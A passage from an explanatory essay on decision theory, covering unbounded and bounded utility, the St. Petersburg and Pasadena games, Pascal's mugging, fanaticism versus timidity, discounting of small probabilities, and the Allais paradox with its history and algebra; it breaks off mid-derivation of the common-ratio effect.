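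In another version, Lin loses money even though she can predict what she will do. The seller will visit her, tell her how A turned out, and offer her B in exchange for A plus $100. Lin knows she will accept, however A turned out. But A and B seem equally good to her now, so she sees the predicted swap as a $100 loss and pays $50 to prevent the meeting. She could have let the seller come and kept A.

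Russell and Isaacs trace this behaviour to a violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if the future is divided into a list of cases, possibly an infinite one, and an agent finds one option at least as good as another in every case and strictly better in some case, she should prefer it overall. Lin prefers A given any particular result for B, and B given any particular result for A, but she can't prefer each to the other overall. Savage's own principle covers only finite lists, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting it also support the infinite version. Agents who violate either version can end up choosing a plan that was sure to be worse than another available plan, and may pay to avoid free information.

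Some philosophers reply that rationality governs what a person does at each moment, not a whole sequence of choices, so a sequence can go badly without anyone having been irrational. Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply would equally undermine the same argument for the finite principle. They seem right, but their case then depends on accepting Savage's sure-thing principle, since anyone who rejects it has little reason to accept a stronger one.

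A ceiling on utility solves Lin's problem. If no prize could be worth more than 2⁴⁰ units, an unplayed ticket would be worth 41 units, by the same sum as for a bank with limited funds, and she would gladly keep any win of 64 or more. But Russell and Isaacs show that an ordinary ceiling isn't necessary. Their example is Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park. No ordinary utility function represents her preferences, since they violate continuity, but she never faces Lin's problem because her options don't get better without end.

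The exact requirement, which Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness, rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed starting point. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies the infinite version of independence exactly when it satisfies Limitedness and ordinary independence. An agent with such a ranking acts as if each outcome had a possibly infinite list of bounded utilities. The agent compares two lotteries by the expected value of the first entry, uses the second only to break ties in the first, and so on.

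### Comparing games without a finite value

An agent who accepts that some games have infinite expected utility still needs to compare them. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game always awards one unit more than the St. Petersburg game on the same coin tosses. It is plainly better, but the usual rule ranks the two games equally because both have infinite expected utility.

Dominance gives the right answer here, but a small change defeats it. The Petrogradskij game is the Petrograd game with one alteration: if the first head comes on toss 100, it pays one unit less than the St. Petersburg game. It no longer dominates, although it is still almost certain to pay more. In 2008 Colyvan proposed comparing options case by case and averaging the differences:

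REU(f, g) = p₁[u(f₁) − u(g₁)] + p₂[u(f₂) − u(g₂)] + …

Here f₁ and g₁ are what the two options yield in the first case, and p₁ is the probability of that case. The sum is f's relative expected utility, and the agent should choose f over g if it is positive. For Petrograd against St. Petersburg, every difference is 1, so the sum is 1. For Petrogradskij, the sum is 1 − (½)⁹⁹, which is just under 1 and so still positive.

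The rule fails when the differences are infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two games by the philosopher Martin Peterson that add a free St. Petersburg ticket to one of the prizes. The player wins the ticket if the first head comes on toss 2 in the Leningradskij game, or on toss 3 in the Leningrad game. Leningradskij is obviously better, since it gives the ticket twice as often. But the sum of the differences includes both plus infinity and minus infinity, so it is undefined.

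The same thing happens with tickets for two separate ordinary St. Petersburg games. Even the natural judgement that these tickets are equally good is risky. Suppose a coin is tossed and, separately, a St. Petersburg game pays X. Ticket 1 pays 2 units if the coin lands heads and 2X if it lands tails, while ticket 2 pays 2X on heads and 2 on tails. Each ticket pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, like a St. Petersburg ticket. Together they always pay 2X + 2, the same as two Petrograd tickets on X. So if tickets with the same odds are equally good, and swapping one for another never changes the value of a pair, then two St. Petersburg tickets on X are as good as two Petrograd tickets on X, even though the Petrograd pair always pays 2 units more.

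This example illustrates a general difficulty. Russell and Isaacs cite a 2009 result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who showed that, given a few modest-looking assumptions, unbounded utility conflicts with the usual assumption that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter.

### The Pasadena game

In 2004, Nover and Hájek introduced a harder case, the Pasadena game, which uses the same coin tosses as the St. Petersburg game. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n units when n is even.

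| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff | +2 | −2 | +8/3 | −4 | +32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | +1 | −1/2 | +1/3 | −1/4 | +1/5 |

Added from left to right, the last row comes to ln 2, or about 0.69. But suppose we take one gain and then two losses each time:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

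Every number from the table's last row still appears exactly once. Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, so the total is now half of ln 2, or about 0.35. Because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity on their own, a suitable order can produce any total.

Nover and Hájek argue that the order of the tosses does not determine the order in which to add up the terms of the Pasadena game. If someone wrote the payoff for each result on a card, dropped the cards and picked them up in a different order, the game would be the same, and the rule for calculating expected utility does not specify an order. Colyvan argued that the question of whether to play is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover disagree in *Perplexing expectations* (2006), and consider the game even more troublesome than the St. Petersburg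 game. The cut-off versions of the St. Petersburg game show that its value is higher than any given number, whereas even the sign of the Pasadena game's value depends on the order of the terms.

Colyvan's later rule helps to compare the Altadena game with the Pasadena game. Altadena pays one unit more in every case, so its relative expected utility over Pasadena is 1. But when the alternative is not playing, the differences are the Pasadena payoffs themselves, and their probability-weighted sum again depends on the order in which the terms are added.

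In the same year as Colyvan's rule, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the game by its average payoff over many plays. If players fix a large enough number of plays in advance, their average payoff is almost certain to be close to ln 2. They will therefore almost certainly lose money if they pay more than ln 2 per play and make money if they pay less. Easwaran calls ln 2 the game's weak expectation and treats it as the fair price. It is weak because the number of plays has to be fixed in advance. A player who can decide after each play whether to continue can almost certainly reach any profit they like, whatever the price per play.

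The proposal gives a plausible answer for this game, but Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, proves that some similar games have no weak expectation. In his Arroyo game, the player wins n + 1 units for odd n and loses n + 1 for even n, with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The products of payoff and probability are again 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. But large payoffs are slightly more common than in the Pasadena game, so a single one can still shift the average of a very large batch. The St. Petersburg game has no finite weak expectation either, since the typical average keeps rising with the size of the batch. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that even when a weak expectation exists, it can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

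Bartha's own alternative measures a game's value by its position between two others. For example, if an agent finds the Petrograd game as good as an even chance between the St. Petersburg game and a game that always pays two units more than St. Petersburg, then Petrograd's relative utility is halfway between theirs. This avoids infinite totals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two lotteries can have the same relative utility in this theory even when the agent strictly prefers one of them.

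Such games are difficult to leave out of the theory, as Hájek and Michael Smithson explain with a choice between pizza and Chinese food. If the agent gives even a tiny probability to ending up in a Pasadena game after either dinner, neither dinner has an expected utility, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. A bounded utility function would remove the difficulty, because the gains and the losses would then each have a finite total, and the order in which they are added would not matter.

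### Is there a ceiling?

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded because this is needed to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox. According to Wakker, he had also derived boundedness from axioms much like Savage's. The appeal to the paradox is weak by itself, since removing a problem is not much evidence that an assumption is true. In *The Petersburg Paradox*, Seidl (2012) describes the proposed solutions as disguised attempts to supply a missing behavioural justification for bounded utility. Lin's sure-loss argument is a better candidate for such a justification, because it gives a reason to limit preferences that doesn't depend on finding a high price for the game counterintuitive.

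The game theorist Robert Aumann answered the case for bounded utility by arguing that the prizes need not be money or commodities. A lottery ticket might lead to an open-ended activity such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that could have spectacular results. It isn't obvious that the value of such experiences must have an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of additional days in heaven.

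Russell and Isaacs take two further objections seriously. Vann McGee observed that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date from which you should give up a thousand years of utter happiness in exchange for a Snickers bar today. This assumes that the chocolate adds the same amount of utility however happy your future is, but an objection by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne avoids that assumption. Their character Methuselah says he would give up a sure $1 for any chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. This sounds perfectly coherent, but it is impossible with bounded utility, because for a small enough chance no number of years would be enough.

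Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences reasonable but are not sure what to think. Someone could offer Methuselah a lottery over lifespans that he would prefer to every lifespan it could give him, and he would then be in Lin's position. He can keep his preferences about years of life if, like Wakker's agent, he declines to rank such lotteries, but he can't rank everything and also keep the infinite version of the sure-thing principle. Philosophers are still working on theories that put no ceiling on utility, which is the subject of Goodsell's dissertation, *Unbounded Utility* (2023).

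Those who accept a ceiling on utility still need to know how high it is, and Savage's postulates don't specify it. If no outcome could be worth more than 10¹⁰⁰ units, the St. Petersburg game would be worth about 333 units, and the agent should give up nearly that much for a ticket that usually wins only a few. A ceiling of 512 units would bring the game's value down to 10 units, but that ceiling is only 256 times the smallest prize, and one that low would also affect choices among a few large prizes at ordinary odds.

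## Should tiny chances of enormous prizes guide a decision?

Unbounded utility causes trouble even when every prize is finite and the game is sure to end. Suppose you value every dollar equally, and someone offers you a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything you own and a 49% chance of losing it all. Accepting multiplies your expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The same is true after every win, so an expected-value maximiser stakes everything in every round.

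| Rounds | Multiple of your wealth if you win them all | Chance of winning them all | Expected multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 in 10¹⁵ | 2.69 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

Suppose you repeatedly stake all your wealth on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. After 100 rounds, your expected wealth has grown about sevenfold, but you are almost certainly ruined. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function rules out this bet, but it doesn't rule out the same bet with utility at stake instead of wealth.

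Pascal's mugging is a less orderly version of the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a large reward tomorrow. Pascal doubts that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger raises the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal sees even a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that he will get them, the expected return for his wallet is 100 happy days, so he hands it over.

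Pascal could reply that bigger promises deserve less belief. This reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that it might, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others. Any claim to be in that position should therefore start with a correspondingly low probability. Yudkowsky objected that someone who reasoned this way would have to reject a theory that implied their actions affect vast numbers of people, even if the evidence for it seemed overwhelming.

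### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) avoids the question of what to believe by stating the odds in advance. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 99.9% probability of working. You accept. He then offers 100 years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and so on.

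| Trades | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the payoff by ten for a tiny extra risk. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such options must have at least one of three features:

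- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any chance above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff that would be better to have at that chance.
- Timidity: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof starts with any sure payoff. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A finite number of these steps can bring the probability down from certainty to any level above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last option in this chain is better than the first, which is recklessness.

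None of this assumes expected utility theory, but the theory's two main versions are easy to classify. An agent with unbounded utility is reckless, because for any chance p there is a payoff with more than 1/p times the utility of the sure one. If utility is the number of years, each of the devil's trades multiplies expected utility by 9.99, so the agent makes them all.

An agent with bounded utility is timid. Suppose x extra years have a utility of x/(x + 100), so that 100 years are worth half the maximum of 1. God's ticket then has an expected utility of about 0.01, and the first five trades raise it to 0.09, 0.50, 0.91, 0.986 and 0.994. The agent now has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years and should stop. Another trade would cut the probability by a thousandth, and even an unlimited number of years could raise the utility of success by only a thousandth of its present level, which isn't quite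 enough to compensate.

Buchak's risk-weighted theory replaces probabilities with transformed weights, but it is not a fourth option, because it is also reckless unless utility has an upper limit. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, question transitivity. But if someone prefers each ticket to the one before and yet prefers the first to the last, the devil could use a money pump on them by selling God's ticket back after the 50,000th trade and starting again.

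### The costs of a ceiling

Stopping after five trades sounds sensible, but other consequences of timidity are harder to accept, especially when the payoffs are other people's lives. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of being triggered and saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify it so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the other 1%. This is surely an improvement. A second modification raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A theory on which a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people is never better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000 must reject at least one of the modifications, even though each multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller, unlikely one by only one life.

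Timidity also makes choices depend on remote events. In the table, n people may already exist in a distant galaxy, and we choose between two policies that would create more people in our own.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy, whatever we do | n | 0 | 0 |
| Small policy adds | 0 | n | 0 |
| Large policy adds | N | 0 | 0 |

Suppose N is a trillion times n, and p is a trillion times q. The large policy then creates a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability. If the distant galaxy were known to be empty, nobody would hesitate to choose it. But in terms of totals, the small policy gives a p + q chance of n people, and the large one gives a p chance of n + N. The small policy therefore offers a slightly higher probability and the large one a vastly larger payoff, and in some cases like this a timid theory must deny that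 the large policy is better.

A ceiling on utility can even make unlikely possibilities matter more. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that past generations also lived well, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world's value is already near its limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might therefore be better.

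These cases count more strongly against a limit on moral value than against a limit on how much one person wants for their own life. It isn't absurd to think that a person would eventually stop wanting extra years, but it is much harder to believe that saving a child matters less because many people lived happily somewhere else.

People who favour a ceiling on utility also have to consider that they might be wrong. Suppose someone gives a small probability to a moral theory on which value is unbounded. If they apply expected utility to their uncertainty between theories, and follow the theories whenever they all agree, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that their own utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, which makes the person reckless, however small the weight. They could avoid this by acting only on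 the theory they find most plausible, but then they would ignore even strong reasons from the others.

### The case for the remote prize

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, concludes that we should accept recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism. The central example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might support infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. The chance that the donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson intuitively favours the malaria charity but argues that this intuition is untrustworthy. In experiments, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.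 This is evidence that people neglect chances they ought to consider, but it doesn't establish whether chances of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ are among them.

Wilkinson's positive arguments are stronger. One assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it should remain so when all their values are multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose someone denies fanaticism because no prize at a one-in-a-billion chance is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If a large enough prize at that chance would be better than saving one person for certain, multiplying every value by 1,000 reverses the judgement, even though the two choices have the same structure. If no prize at that chance is better than even the smallest sure gain, then, oddly, there are two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a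 trivial gain at the higher one.

Another argument uses our uncertainty about ancient history. Suppose the safe option is a sure gain, and the risky option is a tiny chance of an enormous one. Suppose also that we are very uncertain how much good and bad the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained, with small but substantial chances of extreme values in both directions. Our choice can't affect any of it. Yet when we add this uncertain value to both options, the risky total can be at least as likely as the safe total to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. The risky total then stochastically dominates the safe one, and almost everyone agrees that an option that stochastically dominates another is better.

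So even someone who denies fanaticism has to prefer the risky option while the history is uncertain. But if archaeologists established exactly what happened, whatever it was, both options would gain the same known value, and the person would no longer consider the risky one better. Wilkinson calls it deeply irrational to hold a preference that you know you would drop whatever you learned.

### Principles that support both sides

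Fanatics have such preferences too, which is a problem for this argument. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Russell, who devised the story of Lin and the unplayed tickets with Isaacs, examines the principle behind the argument, that one option isn't better than another now if it wouldn't be better no matter what you learned. Fanaticism allows games that, like Lin's, are better than each of their own prizes. If X and Y are two such games and Y has slightly better prizes, Y is better than X beforehand. But whichever finite prize Y yields, it is not better than an unplayed X. So fanaticism violates the principle, and Russell shows that the premises of Wilkinson's argument can't all be true.

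The galaxy case has a similar problem. It assumes that adding the same distant prospect to both options never changes which is better. Russell shows that this assumption conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the total number of happy lives matters. The proof is close to the last section's example of two St. Petersburg tickets that together always pay as much as two Petrograd tickets. If the prizes are happy lives and one ticket of each pair is in a distant galaxy, the assumption makes the Petrograd pair better, although both pairs produce the same number of lives.

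Weaker versions of both principles survive. The rule about distant prospects is consistent, and still supports fanaticism, if it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But Russell asks why anyone would accept the restricted rule except on grounds that also support the unrestricted one. Savage's sure-thing principle can replace the stronger rule about learning. With several other assumptions, including that known distant events make no difference, it implies fanaticism about either gains or losses. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the remaining views. This seems right, and it greatly weakens Wilkinson's claim that denying fanaticism is uniquely absurd.

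Fanaticism has a further drawback when infinite prizes are possible. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a given sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. A fanatic should therefore prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who can either build a magnificent but finite utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, though they are nearly certain that none exists. Fanatical descendants would probably devote almost all their resources to the search, and would continue even as each failure made success look less likely.

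### Treating small chances as zero

Small-probability discounting seems to offer a simpler solution. It keeps utility unbounded but treats sufficiently improbable outcomes as if they had probability zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this for his own game, and in 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took it from mortality tables. A healthy man of 56 ignores the possibility of dying within the next 24 hours, although the odds against it are only 10,189 to 1. With this threshold, only the first 13 outcomes of the St. Petersburg game count, and the game is worth about $13.

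Buffon's evidence shows what people do, but they may not be right to do it. The evidence also depends on considering each day separately. A man who ignored this risk every morning for a year would have ignored about a 3.5% chance of dying.

The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith revived the idea in 2014 with a principle of rationally negligible probabilities. Under this principle, every lottery in every decision has some threshold above zero, and a fully rational agent may ignore outcomes with probabilities below it. Smith argues that no practical rule can require infinite precision, so since everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with probability zero, we should also be allowed some margin around zero. The threshold can differ from one lottery to another, which blocks the objection that someone could ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers.

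This flexibility also limits the principle. In a lottery with finitely many outcomes, the threshold may be lower than the probability of the least likely outcome, so someone can follow the principle and still accept all the devil's trades or pay Pascal's mugger. The principle only permits people to ignore small chances, so someone who pays a fortune for the St. Petersburg game doesn't violate it. Wilkinson adds that if the threshold is fixed, the appeal to imprecision could justify ignoring everything. If a rule about probability zero needs a margin, so does the new rule about the threshold, and we could extend the margin again and again.

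Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends a stronger version, that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Monton argues that maximising expected utility can make people very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. A good average over countless repetitions is little comfort to someone who lives only once. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for personal choices, but replies that in moral choices many agents make many gambles, so some long shots eventually succeed. This reply works only if the gambles are largely independent. Whether positronium could support minds depends on the structure of the universe, so the outcomes for everyone who donates to that research are partly correlated.

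### Where one outcome ends and another begins

A well-shuffled deck of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. The probability of each order is far below any threshold anyone has proposed, yet one of them is certain to occur. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game with the same feature. A computer picks a whole number at random from −1 to some large number, and you win that many dollars. If the largest number is 20,000, the game is worth about $10,000 on average and you can lose at most $1. But each number has a chance of 1 in 20,002, so someone who followed Buffon would ignore every possible result.

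Whether a chance is small enough to ignore also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is too likely to ignore. But it consists of countless slightly different ways of spending those years, each with a negligible probability, and if we ignore them all, the offer is worthless. Barrington (2022) lists related problems in *Deontological decision theory*. Someone who excludes a possibility no longer cares whether its probability falls further or its consequences get worse, and will refuse any bet on it, however favourable the terms.

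If you ignore small probabilities, you can also end up ignoring a large danger that is divided into many unlikely outcomes. Suppose a button gives you $1 with a probability of 50% and otherwise kills you in one of 10,000 equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so under Buffon's threshold you would ignore them all and press the button. Smith could choose a lower threshold for this lottery. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yoaav Isaacs proved in 2016 that Smith's principle, combined with another that Smith accepts, still requires people in some cases to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

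The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes combining neighbouring payoffs before discounting, so that each group has a probability above the threshold. This gives a sensible answer for Pruss's game, although someone still has to decide where each group ends. Beckstead and Thomas suggest tail discounting, a neater repair. An outcome counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The agent compares options by their average over the remaining outcomes and uses the extreme ones only to break ties. In Pruss's game with Buffon's threshold, this sets aside the two lowest and the two highest numbers, which leaves the average unchanged. In the button game, death is the worst outcome and has a probability of 50%, so most of the deaths count.

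Tail discounting still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Long shots just above the threshold also remain attractive. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, then for any sure thing, some finite prize at a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 is better. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise discounting procedure, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to preferences that run in a circle. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help, so discounters again face the choice that the devil's tickets posed.

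In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith doubts that probability is the right thing to measure. Smith adds to decision theory a separate notion of risk that depends roughly on how abnormal an event would be, instead of how improbable it is. This fits the shuffled deck well, because every order is improbable but none is abnormal. It also means that two dangers with the same odds and consequences can deserve different treatment, which many decision theorists will find hard to accept.

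### Whose chances, and over how many decisions?

Discounting small probabilities can give different answers for individuals and for groups. Suppose a policy gives each of a million people a small benefit and an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. If each person ignores that chance, the policy is better for everyone. But the chance that it kills somebody is about 63%, which is too high for a planner to ignore. Petra Kosonen uses this kind of mismatch in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* to answer an argument by Jacob Nebel. Nebel had argued that if a long enough life of barely worthwhile moments is better than a short wonderful one, then a large enough population of people with barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. His argument assumes that a prospect that is better for each person is better overall. Kosonen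 replies that this assumption fails if we should discount small probabilities. Her reply blocks an unwelcome conclusion, but it requires giving up a principle that most people would want to keep.

Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future matter most morally. Kosonen (2023) explains the usual case for it in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*: so many people might live in the future that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs everything nearer. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities should still be longtermists, though discounting might seem to undermine the view. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to reject mainstream longtermist projects for their low chance of success without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.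 For example, the chance that a seatbelt will save your life on a single drive is far below 1 in 10,000. A discounter can answer that we should consider a lifetime of driving, over which the chance is no longer negligible. But then the discounter needs a rule for grouping decisions as well as outcomes, because the combined chance from enough small gambles can pass any threshold.

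## Why do the Allais choices contradict expected utility?

The Allais paradox does not require enormous prizes or tiny probabilities. It came out of a dispute in Paris in May 1952, at a colloquium on risk held by the French research agency CNRS. In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin (2019) reconstructs the colloquium from its proceedings. Savage presented a draft of his axioms there, and the economist Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom. Their opponents were essentially Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat, three Frenchmen trained as economic engineers.

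Over lunch, Allais asked Savage to make hypothetical choices. Allais recalled asking about 20 questions and said that each of Savage's answers conflicted with Savage's own axioms (quoted in Schmidt and Seidl, 2014, *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*). Savage's account describes only two choices, but he admits that his answers violated his theory, and he later reversed one of them. Allais wrote up the example that summer and published it in *Econometrica*, in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (Allais, 1953).

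### Two choices that no utility function allows

Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. The usual modern version is in dollars. You choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 | $1 million |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% | $1.39 million |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% | $110,000 |
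| D | 10% | 0 | 90% | $500,000 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. A makes you a millionaire for certain, so even a 1% risk of getting nothing can seem not worth taking for a chance at $5 million. With C or D you will probably win nothing anyway, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so you might as well try for the larger prize.

Suppose that someone with these preferences maximises expected utility. Preferring A to B requires

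u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides gives

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m)

This is the exact opposite of what the preference for A required, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences.

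The derivation holds however utility depends on money. Since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, we can set u(0) to 0 and u(5m) to 1, which leaves u(1m) as the only unknown. If u(1m) is above 10/11, or about 0.909, the person prefers A and C. If it is below 10/11, they prefer B and D. If it is exactly 10/11, they find the options in each pair equally good.

Ordinary risk aversion, meaning a utility function that flattens as money increases, therefore doesn't explain the Allais pattern. It can only move someone from B and D to A and C. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, anyone with more than about ten cents of other wealth should still choose B and D. The bounded utility function x/(x + 100,000), where x is the prize in dollars, gives $1 million about 93% of the utility of $5 million, so someone with that function should choose A and C. Discounting small probabilities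 doesn't explain the pattern either. Someone who ignored the 1% chance of getting nothing would think that B paid at least $1 million for certain, and would choose it over A.

### A hundred tickets

The algebra establishes the contradiction, but a table that Savage published in 1954 gives a better idea of why the theory rules out this combination. Imagine that someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and that the four options pay as follows:

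| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On the last 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so according to the sure-thing principle those tickets should not affect either choice. On the first 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. The two choices differ only in what the last 89 tickets pay, which is why economists call this Allais pattern the common-consequence effect.

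The independence axiom leads to the same conclusion without any tickets. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A is then an 11% chance of $1 million mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million, and B is an 11% chance of L mixed with the same 89%. C and D replace that 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing. Under the axiom, both choices depend only on whether the person prefers $1 million to L. The argument also assumes that only the final probabilities matter, and Mongin notes that someone who chooses A and D might be rejecting that assumption instead of independence.

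A weakness of the ticket table is that it assigns prizes to specific tickets, while Allais described the options only by their probabilities. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) point out in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that such a description can be translated into states of the world in more than one way. In 1972 Ole Hagen objected that D could just as well pay $5 million on tickets 91 to 100. D would still have a 10% chance of winning, but the sure-thing principle would no longer connect the two choices.

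Mongin considers this a serious flaw in Savage's argument. It shows that the table is not enough by itself, but it doesn't justify the Allais choices for anyone who cares only about the odds. Such a person finds both versions of D equally good, so if they rank C above one, they must rank it above the other. The objection matters only to someone who cares which tickets win, perhaps because they would compare their prize with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket.

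It might seem that the paradox depends on A being a sure thing. But Morlat had already presented an example at the colloquium in which every option is risky, and Mongin reprints it. The prizes are in francs, and the tickets below make the shared outcomes visible:

| Option | 50 tickets | 1 ticket | 48 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer, first choice | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | guillotine |
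| Riskier, first choice | 1,000,000 | guillotine | 1,000 | guillotine |
| Safer, second choice | 2,000 | 1,000 | guillotine | guillotine |
| Riskier, second choice | 1,000,000 | guillotine | guillotine | guillotine |

Morlat said that many people generally considered reasonable chose the safer option when the risks of death were 1% and 2%, but the riskier one when they were 49% and 50%. The two choices differ only in 48 of the 100 tickets, which pay 1,000 francs in the first choice and mean death in the second. Within each choice, those tickets have the same outcome under the safer and riskier options.

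### Scaling down the odds

The common-ratio effect is another form of the Allais pattern. The best-known version comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People first choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice only divides both chances of winning by four, yet many people take the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

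For someone who maximises expected utility, preferring the sure $3,000 requires

u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000) + 0.20u(0)

Preferring the 20% chance of $4,000 requires

0.20u(4,000) + 0.80u(0) > 0.25u(3,000) + 0.75u(0)

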